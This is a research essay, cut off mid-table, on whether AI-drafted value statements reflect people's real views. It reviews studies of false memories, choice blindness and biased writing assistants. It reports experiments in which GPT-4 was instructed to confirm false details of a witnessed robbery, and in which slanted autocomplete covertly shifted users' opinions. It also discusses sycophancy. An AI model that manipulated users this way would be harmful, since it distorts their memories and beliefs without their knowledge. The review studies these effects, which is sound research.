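The clearest experiment on suggestion by an AI interviewer is reported in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), by Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus. The researchers showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop, then divided them into four groups of 50. One group took a memory test without any questioning. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these groups answered on a written form, one in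 a chat with a fixed script, and one in a chat where GPT-4 commented on their answers and was instructed to confirm the false details.

The table gives the average share of the five false details that people accepted in the memory test.

| Questioning before the test | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
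| Chatbot with comments by GPT-4 | 36.4% | 36.8% |

One question mentioned a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. When a participant said yes, GPT-4 told them they were correct, described what the camera had probably recorded and praised their attention to detail. Another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo. GPT-4 replied that the answer did not match the records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. That participant later reported seeing it, which is a shift in Gudjonsson's sense.

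Moving the questions from a written form to a scripted chatbot made no significant difference to the results, but adding GPT-4's comments did. People who received those comments were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had not been questioned, while their confidence in true memories was no different.

Two features of the experiment limit how far it applies to value interviews. Chan and colleagues designed their chatbot to mislead, whereas a drafting model has no such instruction. They also counted any answer on the yes side of a seven-point scale as a false memory, so someone who had decided to trust the police chatbot's records would count the same as someone who could picture the tattoo. But a drafting model, like the police chatbot, comments on answers before it moves on. If the MGE participant accepted the chatbot's account of how she makes decisions because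 it sounded sure, the process was much the same as in the robbery experiment, although nobody intended to mislead her.

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Slip Through the Chat* with 180 people and subtler misinformation, and again found that false memories increased. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that participants were recalling an article they had just read, which had no particular relevance to their lives.

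Researchers know less about ordinary AI interviewers that haven't been told to mislead. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly judged them by the answers they collect, for example by how informative the answers are. By that standard, a leading question that gets a long, vivid answer would count as a success.

Much of the recent work concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with what its user believes. A sycophantic interviewer follows the person's lead, but if it has asked a leading question, the answer it agrees with is partly its own suggestion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which people's attitudes became more extreme and more certain after they talked to agreeable models. People also trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, which would make the influence harder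 for them to notice.

By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that talking to a chatbot brought people who leaned towards opposite choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. In their experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how much money to give to another participant. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then made their choice. Those who talked to the chatbot moved closer together even though it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Of 249 experts asked to predict the outcome, 82% expected people to move further apart. Instructing the chatbot to be even more sycophantic weakened the effect, but people still moved no further apart than those who had talked to no chatbot.

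Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. Their result should reassure people who fear that an agreeable model will make users more certain of whatever they say first. It is less reassuring for a method meant to record the values people already had, because the conversation changed people's choices, and the researchers found no significant difference between moral decisions and others. Someone who starts a value interview with a slogan and leaves with a balanced card may have changed in a similar way. But the chatbot in this experiment gave advice, and a drafting model that mainly asks questions might influence people less.

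### How well do people know their own values?

Suggestion works best where people are unsure. Loftus and Palmer chose to ask about speed because witnesses judge it badly. They cite a test in which Air Force personnel knew in advance that they would have to estimate a car's speed. The car was going 12 miles per hour, and their estimates ranged from 10 to 50.

Acquiescence also seems to be stronger when a claim is unfamiliar. Among respondents in China, the two versions of a question about whether Barack Obama was born abroad produced a gap of 43 points, and many of those respondents had probably given the claim little thought. The American replication asked about a much more familiar claim, the 2024 election rumour that people's pets were being eaten in Springfield, Ohio. On the better panel, the wording made no significant difference.

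Strong opinions may also protect people from chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment on four highly polarised political issues in which standard models had no effect on people's attitudes. But a person with firm views can still read a question carelessly. Seth Hill told IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, that strong liberals and conservatives had acquiesced more than independents, which surprised him. The same sample produced the misleading pattern for education, so this result may not hold up.

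People may also find it easier to be frank with a machine than with another person, as respondents seem to have done in the online version of Britain's Skills and Employment Survey. In *Can AI interview?*, only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. The sample of 41 students was small, but the result suggests that people feel less obliged to a chatbot. If politeness makes a summary hard to reject, a chatbot's summaries should be easier to reject than a person's. That would not help a participant who can no longer tell her own memory from the chatbot's description of it, or one who agrees to save effort.

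People may accept suggestions about their values even though they ought to know them best, since they can accept false suggestions about their own lives. In Loftus's "Lost in the Mall" experiment, researchers tried to convince people that they had got lost in a shopping mall as children. Chan and colleagues report that 35% of participants in a recent replication came to describe a false memory of it. An analysis of 423 people from eight studies of this kind put the rate at 30%. It rose to 46% when the suggestion included details about the person, the researchers had them imagine the event, and there was no photograph of it. These researchers worked much harder to plant a memory than a drafting model would. But an MGE interview may also ask people to recall a time when they lived by a value, and the chatbot bases its next questions on the personal details in the answer.

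People may also know some parts of their values much better than others. The MGE participant held firm on false gods but did not object to "loyalty" and "blessing". She has probably stated her religious commitments many times, but she may never have put into words what she feels when she keeps them. Similarly, the students who watched the crash films knew there had been a crash, but the verb in a question could still change how fast they thought the cars had been going.

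Values cards deal mainly with this less familiar part, because they list what a person attends to and leave out the verdicts. Su and colleagues conclude from their own interviews that people reveal their traits rather than the policies they use to make decisions, which include attentional policies. We can't tell from their study whether people don't know their policies or the interviewer failed to ask the right questions.

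MGE relies on people to spot a card that gets their values wrong, even though they usually can't state those values in a usable form themselves. This could work, because people often recognise a face they could not describe. But experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made, give some reason to doubt that people recognise their own values as reliably as they recognise faces.

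## Would people notice if the statement were not theirs?

Psychologists have tested whether people recognise their own answers by secretly changing them, handing them back and asking for an explanation.

### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), participants looked at photographs of two women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

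Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a later study that describes the experiment, 70% of the swaps were still undetected after the experiment ended. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the swapped-in face had, while others mentioned features of the face they had really chosen, even though they were holding the other picture. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice such a mismatch *choice blindness*.

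Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, adapted the trick to moral opinions. They approached 160 people in a park and gave each a clipboard with twelve statements to rate from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated statements of abstract principles, and the others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

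Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When the participant folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back and came off, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. The experimenter then asked the participant to turn back to the first page, read out three answers and explain them. Two of these answers were now beside reversed statements, so someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden saw a 9 beside the claim that it should be permitted. The experimenter also summed up each answer with a question beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that", much as a chatbot restates an answer before moving on.

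Participants noticed 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Hardly anyone suspected a trick, and those who objected assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Most participants (69%) missed at least one of their two reversals. Hall and colleagues gave the transcripts to three raters who did not know the original answers. The raters unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

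People who described their moral opinions as strong in general noticed no more reversals than anyone else. But the more strongly participants had agreed or disagreed with a particular statement, the more likely they were to object when it changed. They still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. The size of the change may explain some of the difference, because a 9 became a 1 while a 6 became only a 4. The result fits the behaviour of the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card, who objected three times to a card that would encourage what she saw as false religions.

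The same research group tried the trick during a Swedish election campaign. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' answers on disputed issues to place the voters in the opposing political camp. The voters detected no more than 22% of the changes.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the kind of work that companies use to train language models. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better of two AI responses in 20 rounds. In half of the rounds, they then had to justify their choice next to a response headed "You selected this response as the better one." In four of these rounds, it was the response they had rejected. They noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. One participant had preferred a response that used the planet Venus to explain the name "morning star".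 When shown the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

| What the researchers swapped | Study | Share of swaps that people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred face | Johansson and colleagues | 13% at the time, 30% by the end |
| Moral principles | Hall and colleagues (2012) | 34% at the time, 44% by the end |
| Current moral issues | Hall and colleagues (2012) | 49% at the time, 50% by the end |
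| Answers on election issues | Hall and colleagues (2013) | At most 22% |
| Preferred AI response | Wu | 9% |

The studies counted detection differently, so small gaps between the rows mean little. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant wrote that the text was not the one they had chosen, and used language models to do the counting. By a looser standard, 40% of participants showed some awareness. Nine of them described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had not objected to any swap at the time. They may have had doubts and kept quiet, or realised only when asked. Wu points out that the researcher gets the same false answer either way.

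Such errors can also be hard to spot once they are in the training data. Wu deliberately reversed some comparisons and then trained reward models on the data. In the smaller of two models, reversing about 16% of the comparisons halved the average score margin between preferred and rejected responses, while the usual measure of accuracy hardly changed. Reversing close comparisons did far more damage than reversing clear ones. If participants wrongly approve values cards mainly where they are unsure, a developer may not find the mistakes by testing the trained model.

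### Explaining an answer can make it stick

Wrongly approving a card could have a lasting effect on the participant. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found that people's political attitudes can change lastingly when they hold a false belief about their own earlier answers and reason from it. *Confabulation* means sincerely giving a made-up reason without realising it is made up. 1cademy's *False Beliefs and Confabulation’s Lasting Effects on Political Attitudes* (2021), a set of study notes and so a weak source for the details, reports that the change was still present a week later and was larger among people who had argued for the false answer than among those who had only acknowledged it. Strandberg's doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, also identifies confabulated reasoning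 as an important part of how the attitudes changed.

People's memory of what they said may change too. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers swapped some of participants' answers and later gave them a memory questionnaire. When participants had missed the swap, 68% of their later answers moved toward the swapped answer and another 2% changed in some other way. Of the answers the researchers had not swapped, 19% changed.

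These results suggest that asking participants why the card fits them may not fix careless approval. Ruth, the invented participant who believes that a boy must finish what he starts, could approve a card about curiosity because she is tired. If the chatbot then asked why curiosity matters to her, she could easily write a few sensible sentences and might persuade herself. A researcher who called her a week later might find that she still agreed with the card and conclude that it had been accurate from the beginning.

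*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no change in voting intentions after the swaps, although the Swedish election study did find one. It also found that people were less confident in swapped answers even when they had not noticed the swap. If the same is true of values cards, asking participants how sure they are might reveal some errors that a yes-or-no question would miss.

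### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People can also approve a card because it is true of nearly everybody. The *Barnum effect* is people's tendency to accept a generic description as a personal one. The psychologist Bertram Forer published the classic demonstration in 1949. He gave his students a personality test and later handed each of them what looked like an individual result, but was the same sketch for everyone, compiled largely from an astrology book. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated its accuracy above 4 on average.

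Most lines in such a sketch apply to most readers, for instance that they sometimes doubt whether they made the right decision. The students were wrong to think that the sketch showed something about them in particular. A rough way to check a values card for the same problem is to ask who would reject it.

Most atheists would reject the "Religious Adherence" card, but a devout Muslim, an Orthodox Jew and a Catholic nun could each approve all four of its lines. The card adds little to what anyone could have guessed about a woman whose first message in the interview was about what Jesus would want.

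It is even harder to think of someone who would refuse "Igniting Curiosity". A parent who takes away the computer until the homework is done would still like the child to be curious. Ruth could honestly say that she values curiosity. She would have reason to refuse the card only if she understood the question as asking what should guide the answer about the homework. A participant who has just read a pleasant description may well answer whether curiosity is a good thing instead.

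Some of the material from the trial would win approval from fewer people. Klingefjord and colleagues show how criteria from real participants could replace slogans on each side of the abortion debate. One criterion, meant to capture what lies behind "pro-choice", is whether the model can encourage someone to make their own choice without imposing an agenda. A person who believes that abortion is murder would probably reject it, because it treats the choice as open. The criterion on the other side is whether the model can help the person find people in their life with more wisdom and experience. Many supporters of abortion rights would be glad for a frightened girl to talk to an aunt she trusts. Approval of the first criterion is therefore better evidence of a person's position than approval of the second.

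This test depends on guesses about how imaginary readers would respond. To measure how selective a card is, researchers would have to show it, as a *foil statement*, to people whose interviews suggested different values. The broader the card, the less a participant's approval shows that the interview captured her values.

People may approve a statement even more readily when it flatters them. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people accepted false feedback on their survey answers and, at least for the moment, saw themselves as more open towards competing candidates. The researchers note that the feedback was positive and that calling people "wishy-washy" might have produced different results. Both cards above are also flattering, since one describes a loyal believer and the other someone who inspires curiosity in others.

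### Twenty people judge a model's account of them

In the month-long study by Yun and colleagues, twenty participants chatted with "Day", a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed to behave like a curious friend. Its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages about topics such as work, food, games and family. In the interview afterwards, they explored a map of the topics a model had extracted from their chats, then rated answers a model had written on their behalf, and finally compared the model's picture of their values with their own questionnaire answers.

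The rating exercise offers some evidence on generic descriptions. Participants saw four answers to each of five questions and rated how much each was like them from 1 to 6, without knowing where the answers came from. The model had written one answer from the person's chats, one from their scores on 19 values, one from random values, and one intended to be the person's opposite. The answers from the chats averaged between 4.8 and 5.0, depending on the type of question, and those from the scores averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. The opposite averaged between 2.3 and 3.1, and several people spotted it at once.

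The random answers had nothing to do with the person, yet they averaged between 3.4 and 3.7, on the favourable side of the scale for two of the three types of question. Some participants explained that these answers were "nice", or general enough to fit any values. People therefore distinguished their own values clearly from opposite ones, but less clearly from those in the random answers.

For the last part, participants had rated 57 short descriptions of a person from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and the model predicted their ratings from the chats. On average, it matched the participant's rating exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random guessing would match 17% of the time and come within one point between a third and half of the time, depending on the participant's rating. Across values, the model's scores and the participants' scores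 had a rank correlation of about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

These averages hide large differences between values. The table includes kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Value | Predictions within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
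| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Safety and stability of society | 54% | 0.08 |
| Protecting one's public image | 51% | 0.07 |
| Freedom to develop one's own ideas | 75% | 0.01 |

The last row shows how a model's predictions can seem personal when they are not. Three out of four predictions about freedom of thought were within one point, but they hardly distinguished one participant from another. This can happen when most people give similar answers, as they might here, since few of these young and mostly well-educated participants would reject freedom of thought. A values card that praised thinking for oneself would probably please most of them too.

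Participants often objected when they could see the model's reasons. One had rated being wealthy as important to him, but the model gave it a lower rating, partly because he had mentioned eating a good, cheap kebab. He laughed and called the reasoning forced. The model gave a woman the highest possible score for wanting to avoid shame after she had joked that she lived as if embarrassed to exist. She had given herself a 3 and said she did not really care what others thought. Another man rejected the claim that he wanted power over people. He said he liked provoking interesting reactions from the chatbot because he was curious.

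In other cases the model's reasons changed the person's mind. One man had rated his country's security 5 out of 6. The model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. When he read that it was not something he thought about, he answered, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun and colleagues describe this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment over one's own. But a woman who had scored 5 for caring about nature also came to see the model's 2 as fair, since she did little for the cause. Both changed their view after reading a fluent explanation, and an outsider can't tell which of them, if either, was wrong at first.

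When participants compared two unlabelled charts, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model, 15 of the 20 preferred their own. The five who chose the model's chart were not necessarily deceived, since one realised that she had misread some of the questions and another thought that Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle. Most participants could therefore recognise the better record of their own answers, at least when they saw both, whereas a participant in MGE sees only one card.

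Thirteen of the twenty participants left convinced that AI can understand human values, but that figure does not show how many believed it at the start. The participants were 23 years old on average, and the researchers found them through personal and professional networks, so older or more traditional people might judge such a model differently.

### Agreeing with words that do not feel like one's own

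Some participants judged an answer's content separately from its wording, typically commenting that they believed it but would not have put it that way. One woman felt that the answers sounded like her but not really like people, because they were too calculated.

Fiona Draxler and colleagues describe a related gap, which they call the "AI ghostwriter effect". People who used a model to produce a text did not feel that it belonged to them, yet they still presented themselves as its author. A participant who approves a values card makes a weaker claim, since everyone knows that a model drafted it. But she could also approve the text without feeling that it is hers, and a record of only her approval would not show this.

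That distance could make her a better judge of the card, if she reads it more critically because it came from a machine, or a worse one, if she attributes its odd phrases to the machine's style and lets them pass. In the second case, the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card would have had no reason to dispute "loyalty" and "blessing", even if she had noticed that the words were not hers. But the choice of words in a value statement is often also a claim about the person, since feeling loyal to God, for example, is different from feeling grateful to him.

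### Is a card easier to check than a swapped answer?

The studies of choice blindness may underestimate how often people would notice that a statement is not theirs. Hall and colleagues used a magic trick that depended on participants believing they were reading their own answers. A person who sees a number she wrote herself has little reason to doubt the sentence beside it. In a value interview, the participant knows that a model has just written the card, and she has to say whether it is right. The conversation is also fresh in her mind. Even with the trick, participants corrected about half of the reversed moral statements.

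But those statements were the opposite of what people believed, as were the answers that Yun and colleagues' participants found easy to reject. A model that drafts from the conversation will rarely produce a card about obedience for someone who talked about freedom. Its mistakes are more likely to be small, such as a feeling the person never mentioned or the right value with the wrong reason. If people miss half of complete reversals, they may also miss many of these smaller mistakes.

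The participant also has less to compare the card with. In the swap experiments, people had given an answer a few minutes earlier and could in principle remember it. The participant has never written a card, so she has to compare this one with scattered remarks and a general sense of herself.

Wu's tests of language models suggest how much a written record can help. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two responses, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. The models could still read their first answer and its reasons, and nine of them accepted the false claim no more than 1.5% of the time. When the models first gave only a choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. People are not language models, but a participant might likewise catch more errors if each line of the card appeared next to the words it was based on. Several of Yun and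 colleagues' participants objected once they saw the evidence about kebabs and curiosity.

A second model could also compare the card with the transcript, which would save the participant some work. Its prompt would need to avoid indicating what result anyone hoped for. When Wu correctly told the models which response they had chosen but urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

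## Does writing with a biased language model change what people say they believe?

In the choice-blindness experiments, researchers altered an answer after the participant had given it. A writing assistant supplies words earlier, while the person is still working out what to say. To test whether those words affect opinions, researchers have had people write with assistants that favour one side of a public debate, then surveyed the writers about their views.

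### The social media experiment

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported the first large experiment of this kind in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They showed 1,506 American adults a mock-up of a Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society, and asked each to reply in at least five sentences. A control group of 507 wrote without suggestions. The others used an editor that suggested how their text might continue, as many email programs do. For 508 of them, the researchers prompted the model behind the editor to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other 491, that it is bad.

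The experiment used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, so the technology it tested is now out of date. About a second and a half after a writer paused, a suggestion appeared in grey text, letter by letter. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different suggestion or keep typing. In early trials, when writers argued strongly against the model's assigned view, its suggestions tended to shift to the writer's side. The researchers therefore added a second hidden instruction, just before the writer's latest sentence, to keep the suggestions in line with the assigned view. Eighty-six percent of the full sentences the model suggested supported that view.

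Five hundred other people then judged the sentences in the posts. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

After writing, participants took a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Jakesch and colleagues report this difference as *d* = 0.22. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by almost as much (*d* = 0.19).

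The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If opinions followed a bell curve, a random person from the group with the favourable assistant would have a higher opinion of social media than a random person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had made no difference. The assistants changed what people wrote in their posts more than what they later said they believed. The effect on the posts was *d* = 0.5, which corresponds to about 64%.

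Jakesch and colleagues call this *latent persuasion*, in which a writing tool influences people's opinions by making some views easier to express than others. The person whose opinion changes is writing the message, rather than reading one written by someone else as in ordinary persuasion. A model could have this effect even if nobody intended its slant.

### Were people just saving effort?

On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. They wrote about another 25% with the model, usually by starting a sentence and letting the model complete it, and accepted only 11.5% whole. About a quarter of participants accepted nothing, although one in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from the model. These figures matter because participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, so they had a reason to press tab and finish early. If they had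 done only that, the posts would contain the model's opinions and reveal little about their own.

Jakesch and colleagues also compared fast and slow writers. They scored each sentence 1 if it argued that social media is good, −1 if it argued the opposite, and 0 otherwise. Overall, the assistants moved the posts 0.29 points from the control group's average. The difference was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences.

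The larger effect among fast writers doesn't prove that haste made them easier to influence. Accepting suggestions saves typing, so someone who carefully chose a lot of the model's text would also finish early. But if convenience explained everything, the effect should have vanished among people who took their time.

The survey is better evidence against the explanation that participants accepted suggestions out of laziness. A participant who pressed tab to avoid typing had nothing to gain from choosing a different answer to a multiple-choice question later. Some might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but only about 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on people's opinions.

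In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed the typing logs from 1,291 of the sessions. The median participant with an assistant took a quarter of the post from it but finished only about 10% sooner than the median participant without one. Bhat and colleagues estimate that people with an assistant spent at least 37 to 42 seconds of a four-minute task reading and judging suggestions. They did less of the work of thinking up sentences and instead had to decide whether they agreed with the assistant's.

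### What people noticed

Most participants did not notice the slant. When the model's suggestions supported their view, only 10% thought the suggestions were unbalanced. When the suggestions opposed their view, 30% did, but more than half still called them balanced and reasonable. Only a minority thought the model had inspired or changed their argument: 34% of those whose view it supported and about 20% of the others.

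These percentages depend on an unreliable measure of what participants thought before they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end whether they had believed, before the discussion, that social media was good for society. They didn't ask beforehand because people who have just stated an opinion may feel bound to stick to it. The main result doesn't depend on this question, because participants were randomly assigned to an assistant and the groups should have started out with similar opinions.

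But the answers to the question also leaned towards the assigned assistant's view, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some participants apparently remembered their old opinion as closer to the assistant's than it had been. People who missed a swap in the choice-blindness experiments made similar mistakes about their earlier answers. Someone who misremembers this way would sincerely deny that the assistant had changed her mind.

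### The 2026 experiments

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on more topics and measured prior opinions properly. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis later.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had prompted to favour the tests. A third read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without an assistant. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones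 to hide the purpose of the study.

On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the control group. That is about an eighth of the scale's range, and the same average would result if about half of the assistant's users had moved one step and the rest had not moved. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant.

About 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. These people chose to accept nothing, so they may have differed from the control group to begin with. If so, comparing them with the control group probably understates how far they moved. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing started out further from the model's position than the average person in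 the control group.

For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant used GPT-4, and its slant was liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who wrote with it shifted from their earlier opinions towards its slant, while the control group's opinions stayed the same.

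Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who was writing about the death penalty and had typed "In my view," when the model suggested the rest of the sentence. It wrote that the death penalty should be illegal because the Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment, so the model supplied the opinion that the participant had introduced as her own. Roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

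### Warnings made no difference

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. Neither made the shift any smaller, although telling people about a slant should help if it influences them because they don't notice it.

Reports differ on how specific the warning was. Science News compares it with the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, whereas Naaman describes telling people that the AI would be biased. A warning that named the direction of the bias would be more informative than either. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that she had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have had some success against misinformation.

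Unlike misinformation, a slanted assistant can influence a writer without suggesting anything false, as the interviews in *Reactive Writers* illustrate. Bhat and colleagues had 19 people write about social media with an assistant whose suggestions about it were either favourable or critical, then played back a recording of the session and asked what they had been thinking at each step. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health, explaining, "Ultimately, no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!"

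Even if this writer had been on guard against misinformation, she could have checked every sentence and found nothing false, because the bias lay in which true points the model suggested. To correct for it, she would have to know which benefits she would have thought of if the model had not kept suggesting harms. Learning afterwards that the assistant was biased doesn't tell her what those benefits were. Naaman himself uses AI only after he has written down his own ideas.

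### Why did their opinions move?

Suppose Ruth, from the invented homework case, has mixed feelings about social media and writes a post about it with an assistant that is critical of it. The assistant suggests a sentence about addiction, and she adds one of her own about a nephew who is always on his phone. She later says no when asked whether social media is good for society. She might have learned something from the suggestion, trusted the model's judgment, or taken her own post as a guide to what she thinks. Or her nephew might be the first thing that comes to mind when she hears the question. Each explanation fits some of the results better than others.

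A suggestion may change a writer's opinion by giving them a fact or an argument they had not considered. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because the posts leaned towards the model's side from the first sentence, whereas arguments should persuade people gradually. This is weak evidence. The first suggestion could appear seconds after a person began to type, and the researchers measured opinions only once, at the end, so a slant in the first sentence doesn't show when the writer's opinion changed. The fixed list in the 2026 study is a better test. If new information explained the whole effect, the same arguments should have changed opinions about as much when people read them in a list. The list changed opinions less, but people may also take in less when they read a list once than when they see the arguments one at a time.

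**Deference to an apparent expert.** In the 2023 experiment, 84% of people who shared the model's view said it was knowledgeable, and only 15% of those who disagreed with it said it was not knowledgeable. Some of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees took good prose as a sign of expertise. One said the suggestions sounded like the work of someone who had researched the topic, and two said that after a few sentences they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. But if trust were the main cause, warning people that the assistant was biased should have weakened its influence, and it did not. Participants' comments in the 2023 experiment also gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with the assistant.

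**Inferring a view from what one has written.** According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's *self-perception theory*, people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done. Ruth has just written a critical post, so she concludes that she is critical of social media. The related theory of *cognitive dissonance* predicts that people who have written something they don't believe will feel uncomfortable and change their opinion to match it. Both theories fit the weaker effect of the list, because reading arguments does not commit anyone to them. They also fit the finding that the model strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions, although those people may have agreed with it already.

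Dissonance seems a less likely explanation than self-perception. People mostly accepted sentences they agreed with, or at least did not object to, so they had little reason to feel discomfort. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control of their text, so they would naturally take it as their own opinion. One acknowledged drifting from a neutral position but didn't mind, because the suggestions had always been optional.

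The people who accepted none of the model's words are harder for either theory to explain. Their posts contained only what they typed themselves, so they could have inferred a new opinion from a post only if the suggestions had changed what they chose to write.

**Having one side in mind.** Williams-Ceci mentioned another possible explanation to Dolan, *biased scanning*. A person who has just spent several minutes thinking about the harms of social media will have those harms in mind when she gives her overall opinion in a survey. Her answer can shift even if she has learned nothing new and hasn't changed her mind about any particular point. This can explain why people who rejected every suggestion still shifted, because they had to read the suggestions to reject them. It can also explain why the warnings failed, since knowing that a tool is biased does not bring the other side's arguments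 to mind.

Bhat and colleagues found signs of this in the topics people wrote about. They sorted suggestions and posts into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of what the critical assistant suggested and 14.5% of what its users wrote. The effect extended beyond the text people accepted. After at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that a person wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high.

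Part of that association could reflect the writer's influence on the suggestions. A completion continues what the writer has already typed, so a person who starts on loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues accordingly say that their work is not strictly causal. But people with the critical assistant also wrote more about addiction and loneliness than the control group did. People were randomly assigned to the groups, so the assistant must have caused that difference.

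The model could influence what people wrote about even when they rejected its suggestions. One person who disliked social media had an assistant whose suggestions favoured it. This person found the suggestions annoying and deleted them, but then wrote arguments against them. The person's opinion probably did not move towards the view in the suggestions.

Biased scanning and self-perception together explain most of the results, but neither study set out to separate them. A future study could do so by having people list arguments for both sides after writing and before the survey. The shift in opinion should shrink if it comes from having one side in mind, but mostly remain if people are inferring their opinion from what they wrote.

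### Assistants that nobody told to take a side

Commercial writing tools do not usually have hidden instructions to argue for a particular position, such as support for fracking. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without such instructions. They gave each of 1,501 British adults three political statements from a pool of 100, on subjects such as immigration and healthcare. For each statement, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. One of the models then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant could edit the model's version until it reflected their opinion.

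Participants edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were small. In 63% of cases, they preferred it to their own paragraph for explaining their opinion to someone. They had already finished their own paragraph, so choosing the model's saved them no effort. In about half of these cases, they said the model's version reflected their opinion better.

More than 10,000 readers, who did not know which paragraphs came from a model, then rated the paragraphs and their writers. Röttger and colleagues left out cases where the writer preferred their own text, so the results describe paragraphs that people might have used. The table lists some of the changes and how acceptable the writers said they would find them.

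| How the paragraph or writer seemed with AI | Change in readers' ratings, on a 100-point scale | Average acceptability to writers (higher is more acceptable) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
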